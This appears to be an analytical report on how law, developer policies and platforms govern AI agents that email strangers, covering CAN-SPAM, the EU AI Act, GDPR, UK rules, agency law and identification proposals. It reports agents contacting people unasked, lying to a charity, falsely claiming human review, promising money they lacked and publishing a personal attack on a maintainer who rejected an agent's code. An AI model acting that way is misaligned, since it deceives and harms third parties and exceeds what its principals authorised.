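| Emailed thank-you note | No federal rule on contact | No consent; AI notice and privacy notice | No consent; privacy notice |
| Emailed research question | No federal rule on contact, unless it also promotes something | No consent; AI notice and privacy notice | No consent; privacy notice |
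| Call in a synthetic voice | Consent first, whatever the purpose; caller's name at the start | Consent first if it is marketing; spoken AI notice and privacy notice | Consent first if it is marketing and the voice counts as a recording; privacy notice |

### Entries that depend on interpretation

The US CAN-SPAM Act does not apply to a thank-you note or research question that promotes nothing. When an email mixes promotion with other content, the FTC asks whether a reasonable reader of the subject line or the text would conclude that its main purpose is advertising. It considers where the promotion appears and how much of the email it fills. An email that gives a scientist three paragraphs about her dataset and one line about the operator's software is probably a research question, but the Act applies if the dataset gets one line and the software gets three paragraphs.

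Under the US CAN-SPAM Act, even an accurate sending address counts as misleading if someone obtained access to it by false pretences in order to send the message. An operator may therefore break the law if its agent claims to be human when it opens an email account, even if the agent then uses the account to send an honest offer of paid work. The "From" line is not misleading if it accurately identifies a person who initiated the email. "Leo Ashford", the name on one of the iLands letters, is not a person, though the company's domain after the @ sign might be enough to keep the line from being misleading.

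Recipients cannot sue under the federal Act, but some in California sue under a state law on deceptive email. Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026) describes plaintiffs who object to headers that do not expressly name the sender, and says a sender can owe up to $1,000 per email. A sender who lost such a case over 40 emails could therefore owe $40,000. Courts have dismissed some of these suits because federal law overrides the state law.

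In Europe, the main uncertainty about consent is which messages count as marketing. UK law treats charities' appeals for donations as marketing, even though they sell nothing. Parliament recently gave charities their own exception for emailing existing supporters, which they would not have needed if their appeals were not marketing. By the same reasoning, an agent's appeal for money to keep itself running probably needs consent in the UK. In the US, the same appeal may not count as commercial.

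The UK entry for the phone call depends on the meaning of "recorded". The strict consent rule covers marketing calls in which an automated system plays recorded material. An agent that generates its sentences during the call plays no recording, so its operator could argue that the looser rules for live sales calls apply. Under those rules, a business may ring people until they object or join the Telephone Preference Service, the UK's do-not-call list. A regulator could argue that the law defines automated systems by their use of sounds that are not live speech, which fits a synthetic voice.

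### What Article 50 of the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws that requires an AI notice in all four messages. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) has required the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people to design it so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission interprets this duty in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but emailexpert expects regulators to follow them (*Brussels publishes AI Act transparency guidelines with two weeks to run*, 2026).

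The Commission includes agents that manage correspondence, whoever starts the exchange. An agent must tell both the people it contacts and those who instruct it that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. Providers often cannot predict whom an agent will meet, and must then design and instruct it to disclose itself whenever contact with a person is reasonably likely. This would cover an agent like the one in Jha and colleagues' experiment, which was assigned to download a dataset and ended up writing to the website's owner.

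The Commission's example for email is an AI label at the top of the message. On the phone, the agent should begin by saying that it is an AI. A special tone is not enough by itself, and neither is a notice in the terms and conditions, a mark that only software can read, or an ambiguous word such as "assistant". The agent must also say that it is an AI when someone asks or seems confused. Providers can skip the notice only if the use of AI is so obvious that an average person in the likely audience would have almost no doubt about it.

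The $20 offer that DB Pro published ended with the line "Sent by an AI agent on iLands". Readers see such a line only after the pitch, and it names the platform rather than the person the agent acts for. The Commission assumes that every agent has a principal, but it is unclear whom an agent should name if it is working to pay for its own computing.

The duty to name the principal has a weaker legal basis than the duty to disclose AI, because Article 50(1) itself requires only that people be informed that they are interacting with an AI system. A provider that left out the principal's name could argue that the Commission had added a duty the legislators never passed, and the EU's Court of Justice would have to decide.

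Article 50(2) also requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can read. Providers of systems on the market before August had until 2 December to comply. The article exempts systems that only help with standard editing, so a letter that a person wrote and an AI proofread needs no mark.

Anyone may complain to the national authority that enforces Article 50. The maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or the lower of the two for small and medium-sized companies. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million can therefore be fined at most €60,000.

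### Why the disclosure duty may miss the operator

Article 50(1) applies to providers, meaning those who develop an AI system, or have one developed, and put it on the market or into use under their own name. Deployers, meaning those who only use a system under their own authority, must label deepfakes and some published texts but have no duty under Article 50(1).

An operator's duty therefore depends on who developed its agent. A student who writes a few hundred lines of code around a language model, as Alexander Yue did, has developed an AI system and is probably its provider. The exemption for purely personal use would not help the student, because it covers only deployers. Someone who creates an agent on iLands is at most a deployer, and iLands is the provider. A company that only supplies the underlying model is neither the provider nor the deployer of the agent. The European Commission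 encourages such companies to build disclosure into their models but does not claim that Article 50 requires it.

If a deployer tells an agent to sign its emails "Dave" and leave out the AI notice, the deployer has not broken Article 50(1). The platform that provides the agent probably has, if its design allowed this, because a provider must ensure that people get the notice whoever uses the system. This rule is sensible for a platform that sends the emails itself, since its software can add the notice after the model has finished writing. It works less well for a program that deployers run on their own computers, because they can delete the code that adds the notice. Providers have this duty even when they release an agent as open-source software.

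Providers outside the EU must also comply if people in the EU use their system's output. The Commission makes an allowance for incidental or unforeseeable use of systems that are not on the EU market. A provider whose agent may write to anyone in the world would struggle to argue that a letter to Paris was unforeseeable, but it could still argue that a single letter was incidental.

The AI Act does not apply to some research. The Commission gives the example of a team that develops a talking AI system solely to test whether people can tell it from a human. That team does not have to disclose anything under Article 50. A university in the EU might therefore be able to repeat something like the Zurich experiment on Reddit without breaking the Act, though data protection law and the university's own ethics rules would still apply.

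### Whether one email is a direct interaction

The word "directly" in Article 50(1) is hard to apply to email. The European Commission says that direct interaction "typically involves real-time or near real-time interaction", which describes a phone call better than a message read days later. The system must also be capable of a two-way exchange, and a thank-you note may not call for a reply.

The article probably covers even a single email, though a provider could argue otherwise. The Commission's description of direct interaction includes systems that write and send messages to people, and the Commission accepts that an interaction may consist of one exchange. It also uses an agent's email as an example of good labelling, which it is unlikely to have done if it thought such emails were exempt. The article should cover an agent that can read its inbox, even if nobody answers its email.

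It is less clear whether the disclosure duty covers an agent that cannot receive replies. On a literal reading, such an agent may not be capable of interaction, so the duty would not apply. A provider could then avoid the duty by making its agent unable to read a refusal, and a court would have good reason to reject that result.

Human review makes more difference, because a message is exempt if a person has properly reviewed it and sent it as the one conducting the correspondence. In the earlier example, the message to the landlord needs an AI notice if the agent sends it, but not if the tenant reads the agent's draft and sends it. It is not enough that a person could have intervened, and someone who approves 10,000 drafts with one click has presumably not reviewed them properly.

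Recipients therefore cannot tell from the EU notice whether a person chose to write to them. An email from the tenant's agent would carry the same label as the letter to Rob Pike.

### Privacy duties that begin with the address

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies before the agent writes its message, because a named person's email address and the agent's notes about that person's work are personal data. The UK kept very similar rules after it left the EU.

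The operator first needs a legal basis for using the data. When writing to a stranger, it will usually rely on "legitimate interests". It must have a legitimate reason to write and need the data for that purpose, and the recipient's interests must not outweigh the operator's. That comparison depends partly on what the recipient could reasonably expect. A scientist who publishes her address beside a dataset can expect questions about the data. Pike's address came from the record of a code change, and few programmers would expect software to use such a record to send them a thank-you letter.

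The operator must also give the recipient a privacy notice, no later than the first message, because it did not get the address from the recipient. The notice must include the operator's identity and contact details, the purpose, the legal basis and the source of the address. The GDPR therefore requires the operator to identify itself even if a court decides that Article 50 does not.

Finally, the first message must tell recipients, clearly and separately from other information, that they have a right to object. If a recipient objects to marketing email, the operator must always stop sending it. For other messages, the operator may continue only if it has compelling reasons that override the recipient's interests. A second thank-you note is unlikely to meet that test. To honor an objection, the operator has to record the address and make every agent it runs check that record.

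The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces both privacy and electronic marketing law, has examined how these duties apply to AI agents. The risks it lists include organisations defining purposes too broadly so that an agent can take on open-ended tasks, and agents processing more personal information than they need. The law requires a specific purpose, and "do random acts of kindness" would be a poor description of one. Lewis Silkin (2026) quotes the ICO's view that an AI's agency "does not mean the removal of human, and therefore organisational, responsibility".

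The GDPR does not cover individuals' purely personal activities, such as private correspondence, and it covers businesses outside the EU only if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour there. It probably applies if a Californian company's agent emails someone in Paris an offer of paid work, but probably not if the agent sends a thank-you note, although the AI Act may apply to the note.

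UK law has the same limits and no equivalent of Article 50. Yue's agent in California wasn't selling anything when it wrote to Henry Shevlin in Cambridge, so quite possibly no UK rule on contact, disclosure or opt-out applied.

### Marketing rules and fines in the UK

The UK's Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations (PECR) require consent for marketing emails and texts to individuals. Sole traders count as individuals, so the rule would protect a British freelancer in Ernie Smith's position, even though the iLands agents wrote to Smith about his work. It would not protect an employee of a limited company, because the UK does not require consent for marketing to companies.

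The maximum fine for breaking PECR rose on 5 February 2026 from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Cyber Security*. Actual fines have been much smaller. RPC's *ICO issues fines over electronic marketing breaches* (2026) reports fines totalling £225,000 for two companies that sent nuisance messages, announced in January before the maximum rose.

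The regulator's new powers to investigate may matter more than the higher maximum fine, because an operator's logs may be the only evidence of why its agent picked a particular person. The ICO can now compel witnesses to attend interviews and can request technical reports (ICO, 2026). Since June, organisations have also had to acknowledge a complaint about their use of personal data within 30 days.

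British consumer law adds a general ban on misleading customers. According to SCL's *When AI Acts*, the Competition and Markets Authority confirmed in March 2026 that the same rules apply whether a business uses people or AI agents to deal with customers. A business is therefore as liable for an agent's false claims about a product as for a salesman's. The ban covers the offer of paid work, but not the thank-you note or the scientist's email.

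### Who the legal sender is

An AI agent is not a legal person, so responsibility for its email has to fall on the operator, the hosting platform or the developer of the model.

The CAN-SPAM Act covers anyone who intentionally pays or induces "another person" to initiate a commercial email, as a shop does when it hires a marketing firm. An agent is not a person, so the more natural reading is that its operator originates the email using software. The Act's definition of initiating does not require anyone to have chosen the individual recipient, so the operator is covered even if the agent made that choice.

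The exemption for companies that only carry email is harder to apply. It covers automatic transmission when "another person" has identified the recipients or provided their addresses. AgentMail supplies inboxes to agents that may run elsewhere, so a court would probably attribute the choice of recipient to the operator and exempt AgentMail. On iLands, the platform's own software runs the agents. Koebler quotes the founder as saying that the company found no "human orchestration" behind the letters to Sebo. If that is true, iLands will struggle to show that another person chose Sebo as a recipient.

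An initiator whose product or service the email promotes is also its "sender", and LexisNexis explains that certain opt-out duties apply only to senders. When an iLands agent offers research for $20, both the user who created the agent and the company could be senders. The service could belong to the user, but Tedium describes the agents as earning money to pay for their own tokens, not for their creators, and iLands sells the computing that those tokens buy.

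A developer that only supplies the model will rarely be one, because it has not set the goal, transmitted the email or had its product promoted. If it also runs the finished agent on its own servers and sends the messages, its position is closer to that of iLands.

In EU and UK privacy law, the responsible party is the "controller", who decides why and how to use personal data. Two parties who decide this together are joint controllers, and people can object to either of them. If a user gives an iLands agent its character and the platform gives it a search tool, a mailbox and a reason to find customers, the two may well be joint controllers. Inside Privacy reports that the ICO doubts whether end users can always take responsibility for governing agents, so that responsibility may fall on suppliers.

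### What agency law adds

Agency law governs people who act for others, such as an employee who orders supplies for a company. The company, as principal, is bound by what the employee does with actual authority, which includes whatever the employee reasonably understands the task to require. Apparent authority may also bind the company. If it gives someone a title and a business card, outsiders may rely on those even if it privately told that person not to sign anything.

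An AI agent does not fit this framework exactly, because it cannot agree to act for anyone or pay damages. For contracts, almost every US state has partly addressed this problem by adopting the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which lets "electronic agents" form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. If an agent offers a report for $20 and the recipient accepts, the person behind the agent generally cannot back out on the grounds that a program made the offer.

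The operator can also be held responsible when its software makes a false promise. Riedl and Desai's *AI Agents and the Law* mentions an Air Canada chatbot that promised a customer a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

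Riedl and Desai are more concerned about outsiders who do not know whom an agent represents. If a human agent names the principal and has authority, the contract is between the principal and the outsider. If the agent hides the principal, the outsider can sue the agent personally. Human agents also implicitly guarantee that they have the authority they claim, and may have to pay if they lack it. Both rules give human agents a reason to disclose whom they work for.

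Neither rule works when the agent is software. The software risks nothing by concealing its operator, and the outsider may find nobody to sue. Riedl and Desai want developers to train models to disclose the principal as part of being honest. They suggest that a court might hold developers liable for hiding whom an agent works for or for leaving disclosure out of its training. Such liability is a prediction, and an operator's instructions can override good training. But the prospect of liability gives developers a reason to care about a message for which they would not be the legal sender.

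Their analysis concerns online commerce, where a seller can rely on a credit card company to establish that someone will pay. They acknowledge that this protection is missing when an agent makes promises or negotiates before any payment, as is usually the case when it emails a stranger. In AI Village, for example, an agent recruited professors for an experiment whose plans promised participants money the agents could not provide. A professor who relied on such a promise might have had a claim against Sage, because the project had given the agent an email account and left it to recruit people.

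Agency law does little for someone who did not want the email. It protects outsiders who make a deal or rely on a statement, and Pike did neither. It can help identify who is responsible for a message, but a rule on unsolicited contact has to come from elsewhere.

### How many first emails one person could lawfully receive

An opt-out law allows every sender to write once before the recipient has had a chance to refuse. Suppose that 27,000 different people each run one agent on iLands, and that each counts as a separate sender of its commercial emails. Under US law one person could then receive

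27,000 senders × 1 first email = 27,000 lawful emails

without having agreed to any of them. If it takes 30 seconds to open an email and refuse further ones, the recipient needs 225 hours, or more than five weeks of full-time work, to refuse them all.

The total can be higher because each sender has ten business days to act on a refusal. If every agent sent one more email on each of those days after its first, the recipient would get 11 from each, or 297,000 in all. Using the count of 77,508 agents that iLands published in October would add more than 50,000 first emails.

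No one is likely to receive nearly this many letters, because most agents have no reason to write to the same person. Sebo's 40 letters a week is a more realistic rate. If each letter came from a new agent and he used his legal right to refuse every time, the 27,000 agents could keep sending him first letters for 675 weeks, or about 13 years, without any of them breaking the rule.

If iLands were the sender of all the letters, one refusal would cover every agent. At 40 letters a week, about 80 more could arrive in the ten business days the law allows before they would have to stop. The U.S. Code lets the FTC shorten this period by regulation after weighing recipients' interests against the burden on senders. A much shorter period would be a small burden for software that can check a list before each email.

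### The case for treating the platform as the sender

The case is strongest when the platform runs the agents, sends their mail from its own domain and earns money from their work. All the offers Smith received came from iLands' domain. In the CAN-SPAM Act, the US Congress declared that people have a right to refuse further commercial email "from the same source". Someone who gets a dozen emails from one company's domain would naturally see that company as the source. The declaration is a statement of policy and does not replace the Act's definition of a sender, but a court could use it to choose between two plausible readings.

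Only the platform can apply one person's refusal to every agent. The user who created Leo Ashford could not have stopped the other agents even if Smith had asked. iLands soon added a link that let people refuse emails from either one agent or all of them, so this was feasible. Offering both options also answers the objection that a single refusal would cut people off from agents they want to hear from.

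Under the FTC's guidance, several businesses that promote their services in one email may designate one of them as the sender, if the email promotes that business's own services and names it in the "From" line. A platform could take on this role for all the agents it runs. It could also keep the list of people who have opted out, because the FTC lets businesses share opted-out addresses with a company they hire to help them comply.

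A company could not easily avoid this by claiming that each agent is a separate division writing under its own name. A character that a user invented on a website is hardly a division of the company, and a footer naming iLands would defeat the claim anyway.

The argument should not extend to every company that supplies an email account. Otherwise Google would be the sender of every advertisement from a Gmail address, and one refusal could block millions of unrelated businesses. A reasonable test is whether the platform runs the software that chooses the recipients. Kgomo reports from iLands' documentation that iLands' agents can research the public web and contact people from their own addresses, subject to permissions. iLands would therefore count as a sender under this test, and AgentMail generally would not.

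Platforms could respond by moving the agents' software onto users' own computers or giving each user a separate domain. A separate domain alone should make no difference, since the platform would still be running the agent. If the software runs on users' computers, the operator becomes the natural sender again, and a recipient has to refuse each operator separately. If an agent does not name its operator, as Tenner did not, the recipient does not know whom to refuse.

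## Rules set by AI developers, platforms and online communities

A regulator cannot act against an operator it cannot identify. Rules set by developers and platforms can sometimes work even when the operator is unknown, because a developer can train its model not to write to strangers and an email provider can block an outgoing message.

### How developers want their models to treat strangers

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish rules for how their models should behave, and a usage policy that customers must follow as a condition of access. The companies train their models to follow the behavior rules, which can stop a model from sending an unsolicited email. They usually enforce the usage policy after something has gone wrong, by closing the customer's account.

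The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists sending emails as a side effect, along with spending money and deleting files. A model should minimise side effects and choose the approach that least disrupts the user "as well as non-users". It must also work within an agreed scope, which defines what it may do towards the goal, which side effects are acceptable and when it has to ask. If it cannot finish the task within that scope, it should tell the user and seek approval. For example, if a user is having difficulties with a peer, the model may offer advice, but "in no circumstances should it go off and autonomously message the peer".

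OpenAI added the rules on scope and side effects in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, OpenAI still expects models to control real-world effects carefully when they fill in details themselves. The company's summary of its August 2026 update mentions teenagers, false premises and how the model describes its own limits, but no change to the rules on scope and side effects.

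These rules clearly cover the agent in Jha and colleagues' experiment that failed to download a dataset and wrote to the website's owner. They fit the Christmas emails less well, because a model should not set out to benefit humanity unless someone explicitly instructs it to, and Sage had told its agents to perform acts of kindness. The Model Spec also forbids a model to pursue its own survival or gather computing power as a goal in itself. But if a platform tells an agent to earn its running costs, survival becomes part of the agent's instructions, and the model may then pursue it. The rules therefore restrain an agent that strays from its task much more than one whose task is to approach strangers.

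Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on the model's judgement. Anthropic wants Claude to be helpful while avoiding "actions that are unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". The constitution's list of good professional habits includes staying within the scope of one's instructions and not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf. That rules out telling one charity that another has adopted a tool when it has not, as Claude agents in AI Village did two months before Anthropic published the document. Truthful but unwanted letters are a harder case because they deceive no one and do little harm. The model has to judge whether a stranger would want such a letter, and Sage found that its agents often overestimated how much strangers would.

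### Whether a model may deny being an AI

Anthropic's rule is that Claude must "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know", in the version quoted in thezvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. An operator may give Claude another name and personality, but may not have it claim to be human to someone who sincerely asks. A stranger who gets an email from Claude is not a user in Anthropic's sense, but the constitution's general rule against lying covers anyone Claude deals with.

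OpenAI's default rule is that a model should not mislead users or third parties, but a customer can override this with an explicit instruction. In one example, a company tells the model to play a bot called Fred and deflect questions about which model it runs on. OpenAI considers it correct for the model to comply, but warns that using a model to mislead people may break its usage policies. Fred still says it is a bot, so the example does not involve a model claiming to be human.

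Anthropic expects the model to refuse, which protects the recipient even if nobody is monitoring the account. OpenAI relies more on enforcement against the customer, which requires someone to notice a violation. Neither approach does much for someone who receives a single email, because they can't ask the question until they have read it.

### What customers may not do

The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bans use of its services for "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". It does not define spam, and it does not explicitly require messages to disclose that the sender is an AI or to offer an opt-out. If spam means bulk mail, a user whose agent writes one personal letter a week is not sending spam, even if 27,000 other users do the same. Some other bans are clearer. For example, an agent may not campaign for a political candidate, whether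 its emails are personal or sent in bulk.

Anthropic's usage policy also prohibits spam. Its September 2025 version requires customer-facing chatbots and interactive agents to disclose that they are AI at the start of a session. This goes further than OpenAI's wording, but the term "session" fits a chat better than an email.

OpenAI used to review applications before they were released to the public. According to its changelog, it stopped making developers wait for approval in October 2022, and the next month it replaced registration with monitoring. It has since brought back approval for national security and law enforcement uses, and for companies that give others direct access to its models. An application does not need approval merely because it runs on an OpenAI model, so a platform like iLands could probably operate without it.

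A developer monitoring its model can see that it is drafting a thank-you letter, but often cannot tell whether the recipient is a friend of the operator or a stranger. The developer could learn this from a complaint, but the recipient may not know which company to complain to. The model's name in the email could help identify the company, but the agent may get the name wrong or leave it out.

### Published rules and actual behaviour

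A developer may publish a rule and still fail to train its model to follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model flatter users excessively, which the Model Spec discouraged. One cause was a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

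Jha and colleagues found 192 instances of unauthorised outreach by GPT-5, also an OpenAI model. OpenAI released GPT-5 before it published its rules on scope and side effects, so the result shows why such rules were needed but is little evidence of whether they work. Repeating the experiment on a newer model would be a fairer test of the rules.

### The 2025 AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines what companies disclose about 30 finished agent products, chosen from 95 candidates. To qualify, an agent had to pursue broad goals with little supervision, be available to the public and be usable without programming skills. It also had to be prominent, for example because many people searched for it or its developer was worth at least $1 billion. Twelve of the products are chat programs with tools, five operate a browser or device, and thirteen automate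 tasks for businesses.

The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in total, from public material available by the end of 2025. A second researcher checked every entry. The companies then had four weeks to correct the entries, and the developers of four agents sent substantive comments.

| What the public documents showed | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI | 21 |
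| Stable technical identifiers that a website can check | 7 |
| Web traffic made to resemble a person using Chrome | 6 |
| An explicit statement that the company's crawlers respect robots.txt | 6 |
| No clear statement on robots.txt, captchas or methods of web access | 16 |

The identifiers in the second row are the label that a program sends with each request to a website and the range of internet addresses it uses. They help a site owner recognise an agent, but they don't help the recipient of an email do so. Companies that sell agents to businesses generally leave disclosure to the business, much as the law often leaves it to the operator.

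Staufer and colleagues did not test how any agent behaved. They wrote "None found" where they found no information and "None" only where they had confirmed that a feature was absent. Their summary states that most agents do not disclose their AI nature by default, but the evidence shows only that most companies have not documented such disclosure. The entries also cover the product but not its underlying model. An agent that runs on Claude may disclose that it is an AI because of Anthropic's training, even if the company selling the agent has never mentioned the subject.

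The opposite error is also possible. Google had promised that Duplex would disclose itself, but it made a real call without doing so. Most of the published iLands letters carried a label, although iLands is not the kind of prominent product the Index was designed to cover. Measuring how often agents disclose themselves would require giving many agents the same tasks, letting them write to test inboxes, and counting the disclosures.

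The Index also combines disclosure to users and disclosure to third parties in a single figure. This understates how much third parties depend on a rule, because they may not know that a message came from an AI, whereas someone who opens ChatGPT knows what it is.

### How agents treat robots.txt

The statements about robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website robots should avoid but that they can ignore, concern crawlers that collect pages in bulk. Agents that fetch a page for one user often ignore the file. According to Staufer and colleagues, Perplexity, which makes the browser agent Comet, argues that such an assistant works "just like a human assistant". Another company, Browser Use, advertises that its agent gets past systems designed to block bots.

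Perplexity's argument is reasonable for reading public pages, because a person may look at them and sending software instead puts no more load on the site. The argument is weaker when the agent hides what it is, because the site owner then cannot apply a different rule to software. Amazon threatened legal action over the failure of Perplexity's Comet browser to identify itself, and then sued Perplexity. The argument also doesn't justify writing to the people named on a page.

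### The companies that supply mailboxes

A mail company is better placed than the developer to limit volume, because it can count messages without judging their content. AgentMail allows an inbox ten outgoing emails a day until a human verifies it. That limit would have stopped two AI Village agents after ten emails each on the first day of their kindness week, when one sent 11 and the other 24. Google bans unsolicited commercial mail from Gmail and limits an ordinary personal account to about 500 messages a day, a tenth of the volume at which its bulk-sender rules begin.

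An operator with 10,000 emails to send needs 20 days under the Gmail limit and 1,000 days under the AgentMail limit, unless they open more inboxes. Neither limit helps a person who objects to the first email.

A limit of ten emails a day is also crude, because it would delay a tenant writing to 15 landlords but allow ten pointless thank-you letters. A provider could instead count first messages to new addresses separately from replies, and raise the limit for accounts whose recipients answer.

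Newer services compete on what an agent can do with its mailbox. *Anyone can email your agent (MachineMail)* (Neely, 2026) describes MachineMail, which launched in early November 2026 with inboxes that can sign up for services and reply to anyone. Neely worries that strangers will send instructions that trick the agent. The service scores every incoming message for hostile intent before the agent reads it, which protects the agent's owner, the paying customer. People who receive the agent's messages pay nothing and have to rely on the provider's wish to keep a good reputation with other mail companies.

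### How Wikipedia admits bots

Wikipedia's editors have dealt with automated accounts for two decades. On the English edition, anyone who wants to run a bot must first describe its task in a public request. Other editors comment, and a group of experienced volunteers decides whether to allow a trial, often of a few dozen edits. If the results are good, the group approves the bot for that task, and the operator must apply again before giving it a substantially different one.

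On Wikipedia, a bot gets its own account, normally with "bot" in the name, and a page that identifies the operator. The operator may use a pseudonym but must answer questions and repair damage. The software flags the account so that editors can filter its changes out of their lists. Bots doing non-urgent work should make no more than about one edit every ten seconds. If a bot misbehaves, any administrator can block it at once, and many operators provide a switch that other editors can use to stop it.

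The speed limit alone would do little for recipients of email, because one message every ten seconds is still 8,640 a day. The limit protects the servers and gives people time to notice a mistake, while the approval process determines whether the task should happen at all. In Sage's project, a trial would have meant sending a handful of thank-you letters and waiting for reactions before sending more. An early "Stop" from someone like Guido van Rossum would have counted against approval. Sage's agents instead counted a letter as a success once Gmail had sent it.

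Editors can also tag their own discussion pages to ask bots not to post there. Like robots.txt, the tag works only if the operator has programmed the bot to check for it.

If a volunteer spent half an hour reviewing each of the 77,508 agents that iLands reported in October, the work would take almost 39,000 hours, or about 20 years full-time. Approving each kind of task or each platform would be more realistic, but reviewers would know less about what any one agent was going to write. Email also has no single site where administrators can lock an account out, as Wikipedia does.

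### Open-source projects and AI-written contributions

Open-source maintainers face a problem closer to that of someone with a public email address. They invite contributions from strangers, and someone has to read each one to judge its quality. Their recent policies differ considerably.

Since June 2025, QEMU, a program that lets one computer imitate another, has declined contributions believed to contain AI-generated content. Contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their code, and QEMU's developers doubt, on copyright grounds, that anyone can do so for a model's output. Fedora, a version of Linux, has allowed AI-assisted contributions since October 2025, as long as a person takes responsibility for the result and discloses significant use of AI.

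LLVM, a set of tools for turning source code into programs, adopted a policy in January 2026 that is mainly about maintainers' time. A person must read and review AI-written material before asking anyone else to, and agents may not act in the project's online spaces without human approval. A contribution should also be worth more to the project than the time it takes to review. The policy is close to Willison's rule that a person must decide to take up a stranger's time, but it also includes a test of value like the one Sage later adopted.

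The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws at the end of January 2026, after people had sent them many AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. A rule against bad reports had to be enforced one report at a time. Ending the payments removed one reason to send such reports, though it also took the reward away from honest researchers.

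These policies require less of an operator than Wikipedia's does. Most projects do not approve agents in advance, and a maintainer usually has to open a contribution before rejecting it. An operator can also falsely claim to have reviewed the code. The threat of a ban still matters to people who want to keep contributing, as researchers at the University of Minnesota found when Linux kernel maintainers banned their whole university.

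The threat of exclusion from an online community is less of a deterrent to an agent with nothing to lose. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting library matplotlib, closed a contribution from an AI agent because the project wanted a human contributor. The agent then published a blog post attacking him personally. The project had enforced its rule, but it had no power over what the agent wrote elsewhere.

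### Where these rules can be enforced

| Rule | When it takes effect | How an operator can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer trains the model to stay within its task | Before contact | Make writing to strangers part of the task |
| A developer bans spam | Usually after monitoring or a complaint | Run an openly released model |
| A mail company caps each inbox | Before contact, once the agent reaches the cap | Open more inboxes or run a mail server |
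| Wikipedia requires approval | Before the bot starts regular work | Use an undeclared account until someone notices |
| An open-source project requires human review | Usually after a maintainer has read the contribution | Claim that a person reviewed it |

Openly released models are the largest gap in the developers' rules. OpenAI says it published two such models in August 2025 for people who wanted to run and customise them on their own computers. Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer cannot watch what it writes or cut off access. A model trained to stay within its task will still tend to do so wherever it runs. But an operator can retrain it, and a small model that runs on rented hardware is good enough to write a sales letter.

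An operator with an open model still has to send its mail through a provider, or through a server that other providers will accept mail from. Tenner, the agent that wrote to Schneier, reported that six of seven receiving servers accepted its messages, so delivery is easy at small volumes. It gets harder as an operator sends more, because a new server with no reputation that suddenly sends mail to thousands of people looks like a spammer's.

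Communities have the firmest control, but only over their own spaces. A software project can close its repository to all outside contributions, but an agent can still email the project's programmers, because the public record of their code changes often includes their email addresses.

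## Proposals for identifying an agent and the person behind it

Wikipedia's administrators can block a bot and question its operator because every approved bot has an account and a page that identifies who runs it. Someone who gets an email from an AI agent usually has only the sender's own description to identify it. Engineers, lawyers and standards bodies have proposed several more reliable ways for recipients and websites to identify an agent and the person behind it.

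| Proposal | What the recipient or website sees | Who vouches for it | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-language notice | A sentence in the message | Only the sender | Nothing the reader can check |
| Email header | A field that mail software reads and people rarely see | Only the sender | Nothing by itself |
| Agent identifier | A code that leads to a record about the agent | Usually the company running the agent | Which agent acted, if the record is genuine |
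| Authenticated delegation | A digital permission with limits and an end date | The principal and a login provider | An account holder authorised the agent |
| Signed web request | A signature attached to the request | Whoever controls a web address | The signer held a key published at that address |
| Agent registry | An entry naming a person or company | The registry | Somebody is answerable for the agent |
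| Personhood credential | A proof that contains no name | A government or other issuer | A real person holds the credential |

### Notices for people and headers for software

The easiest proposal to adopt is a sentence at the top of the message, such as "An AI agent chose to write to you on behalf of Jane Smith, and no person read this email before it went out." That would answer most of what Rob Pike and Kgomo wanted to know. But anyone can type it, and a model can get it wrong. The agent "Sam Ellis" told Toby Ord that a human reviewed its publication decisions, and the letter gave Ord no way to check. A reader can check such a notice only through another source, for instance by finding Jane Smith's own website and asking her.

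Email already has a header for marking automatic messages, called "Auto-Submitted". RFC 3834, a standard that Keith Moore wrote in 2004, defines it mainly to stop two automatic responders from answering each other endlessly. Its value is "auto-generated" for a message that a program starts, "auto-replied" for an automatic answer, and "no" for a message from a person. An agent's first email to a stranger would fit "auto-generated". A mail program could then file the email separately before the recipient saw it, which would be harder if only a sentence in the text identified the sender as an agent.

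The Auto-Submitted email header field is currently too coarse to identify messages that no person reviewed. A nightly backup report and a flight reminder may both carry the value "auto-generated", so someone who filtered on it would lose messages they want. RFC 3834 allows later standards to add values, and engineers could define one for unreviewed messages.

A new value would still depend on the sender to supply it truthfully. The AI Village agents typed their emails into Gmail's web page, which has no box for this header, so Google would have had to know that an agent was typing and add the header itself. The sender's DKIM signature can cover the header, which lets the recipient check whether anyone changed it on the way, but not whether the value was true when it was sent.

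### Identifiers for individual agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, because the model's name is not enough to investigate an incident. Similarly, an aviation investigator needs to know which Boeing 747 was involved as well as what all 747s have in common. The identifier would link to a record that might list the system's safety certifications, past incidents and the person to contact if it malfunctions. The company that deploys the system would normally issue the identifier.

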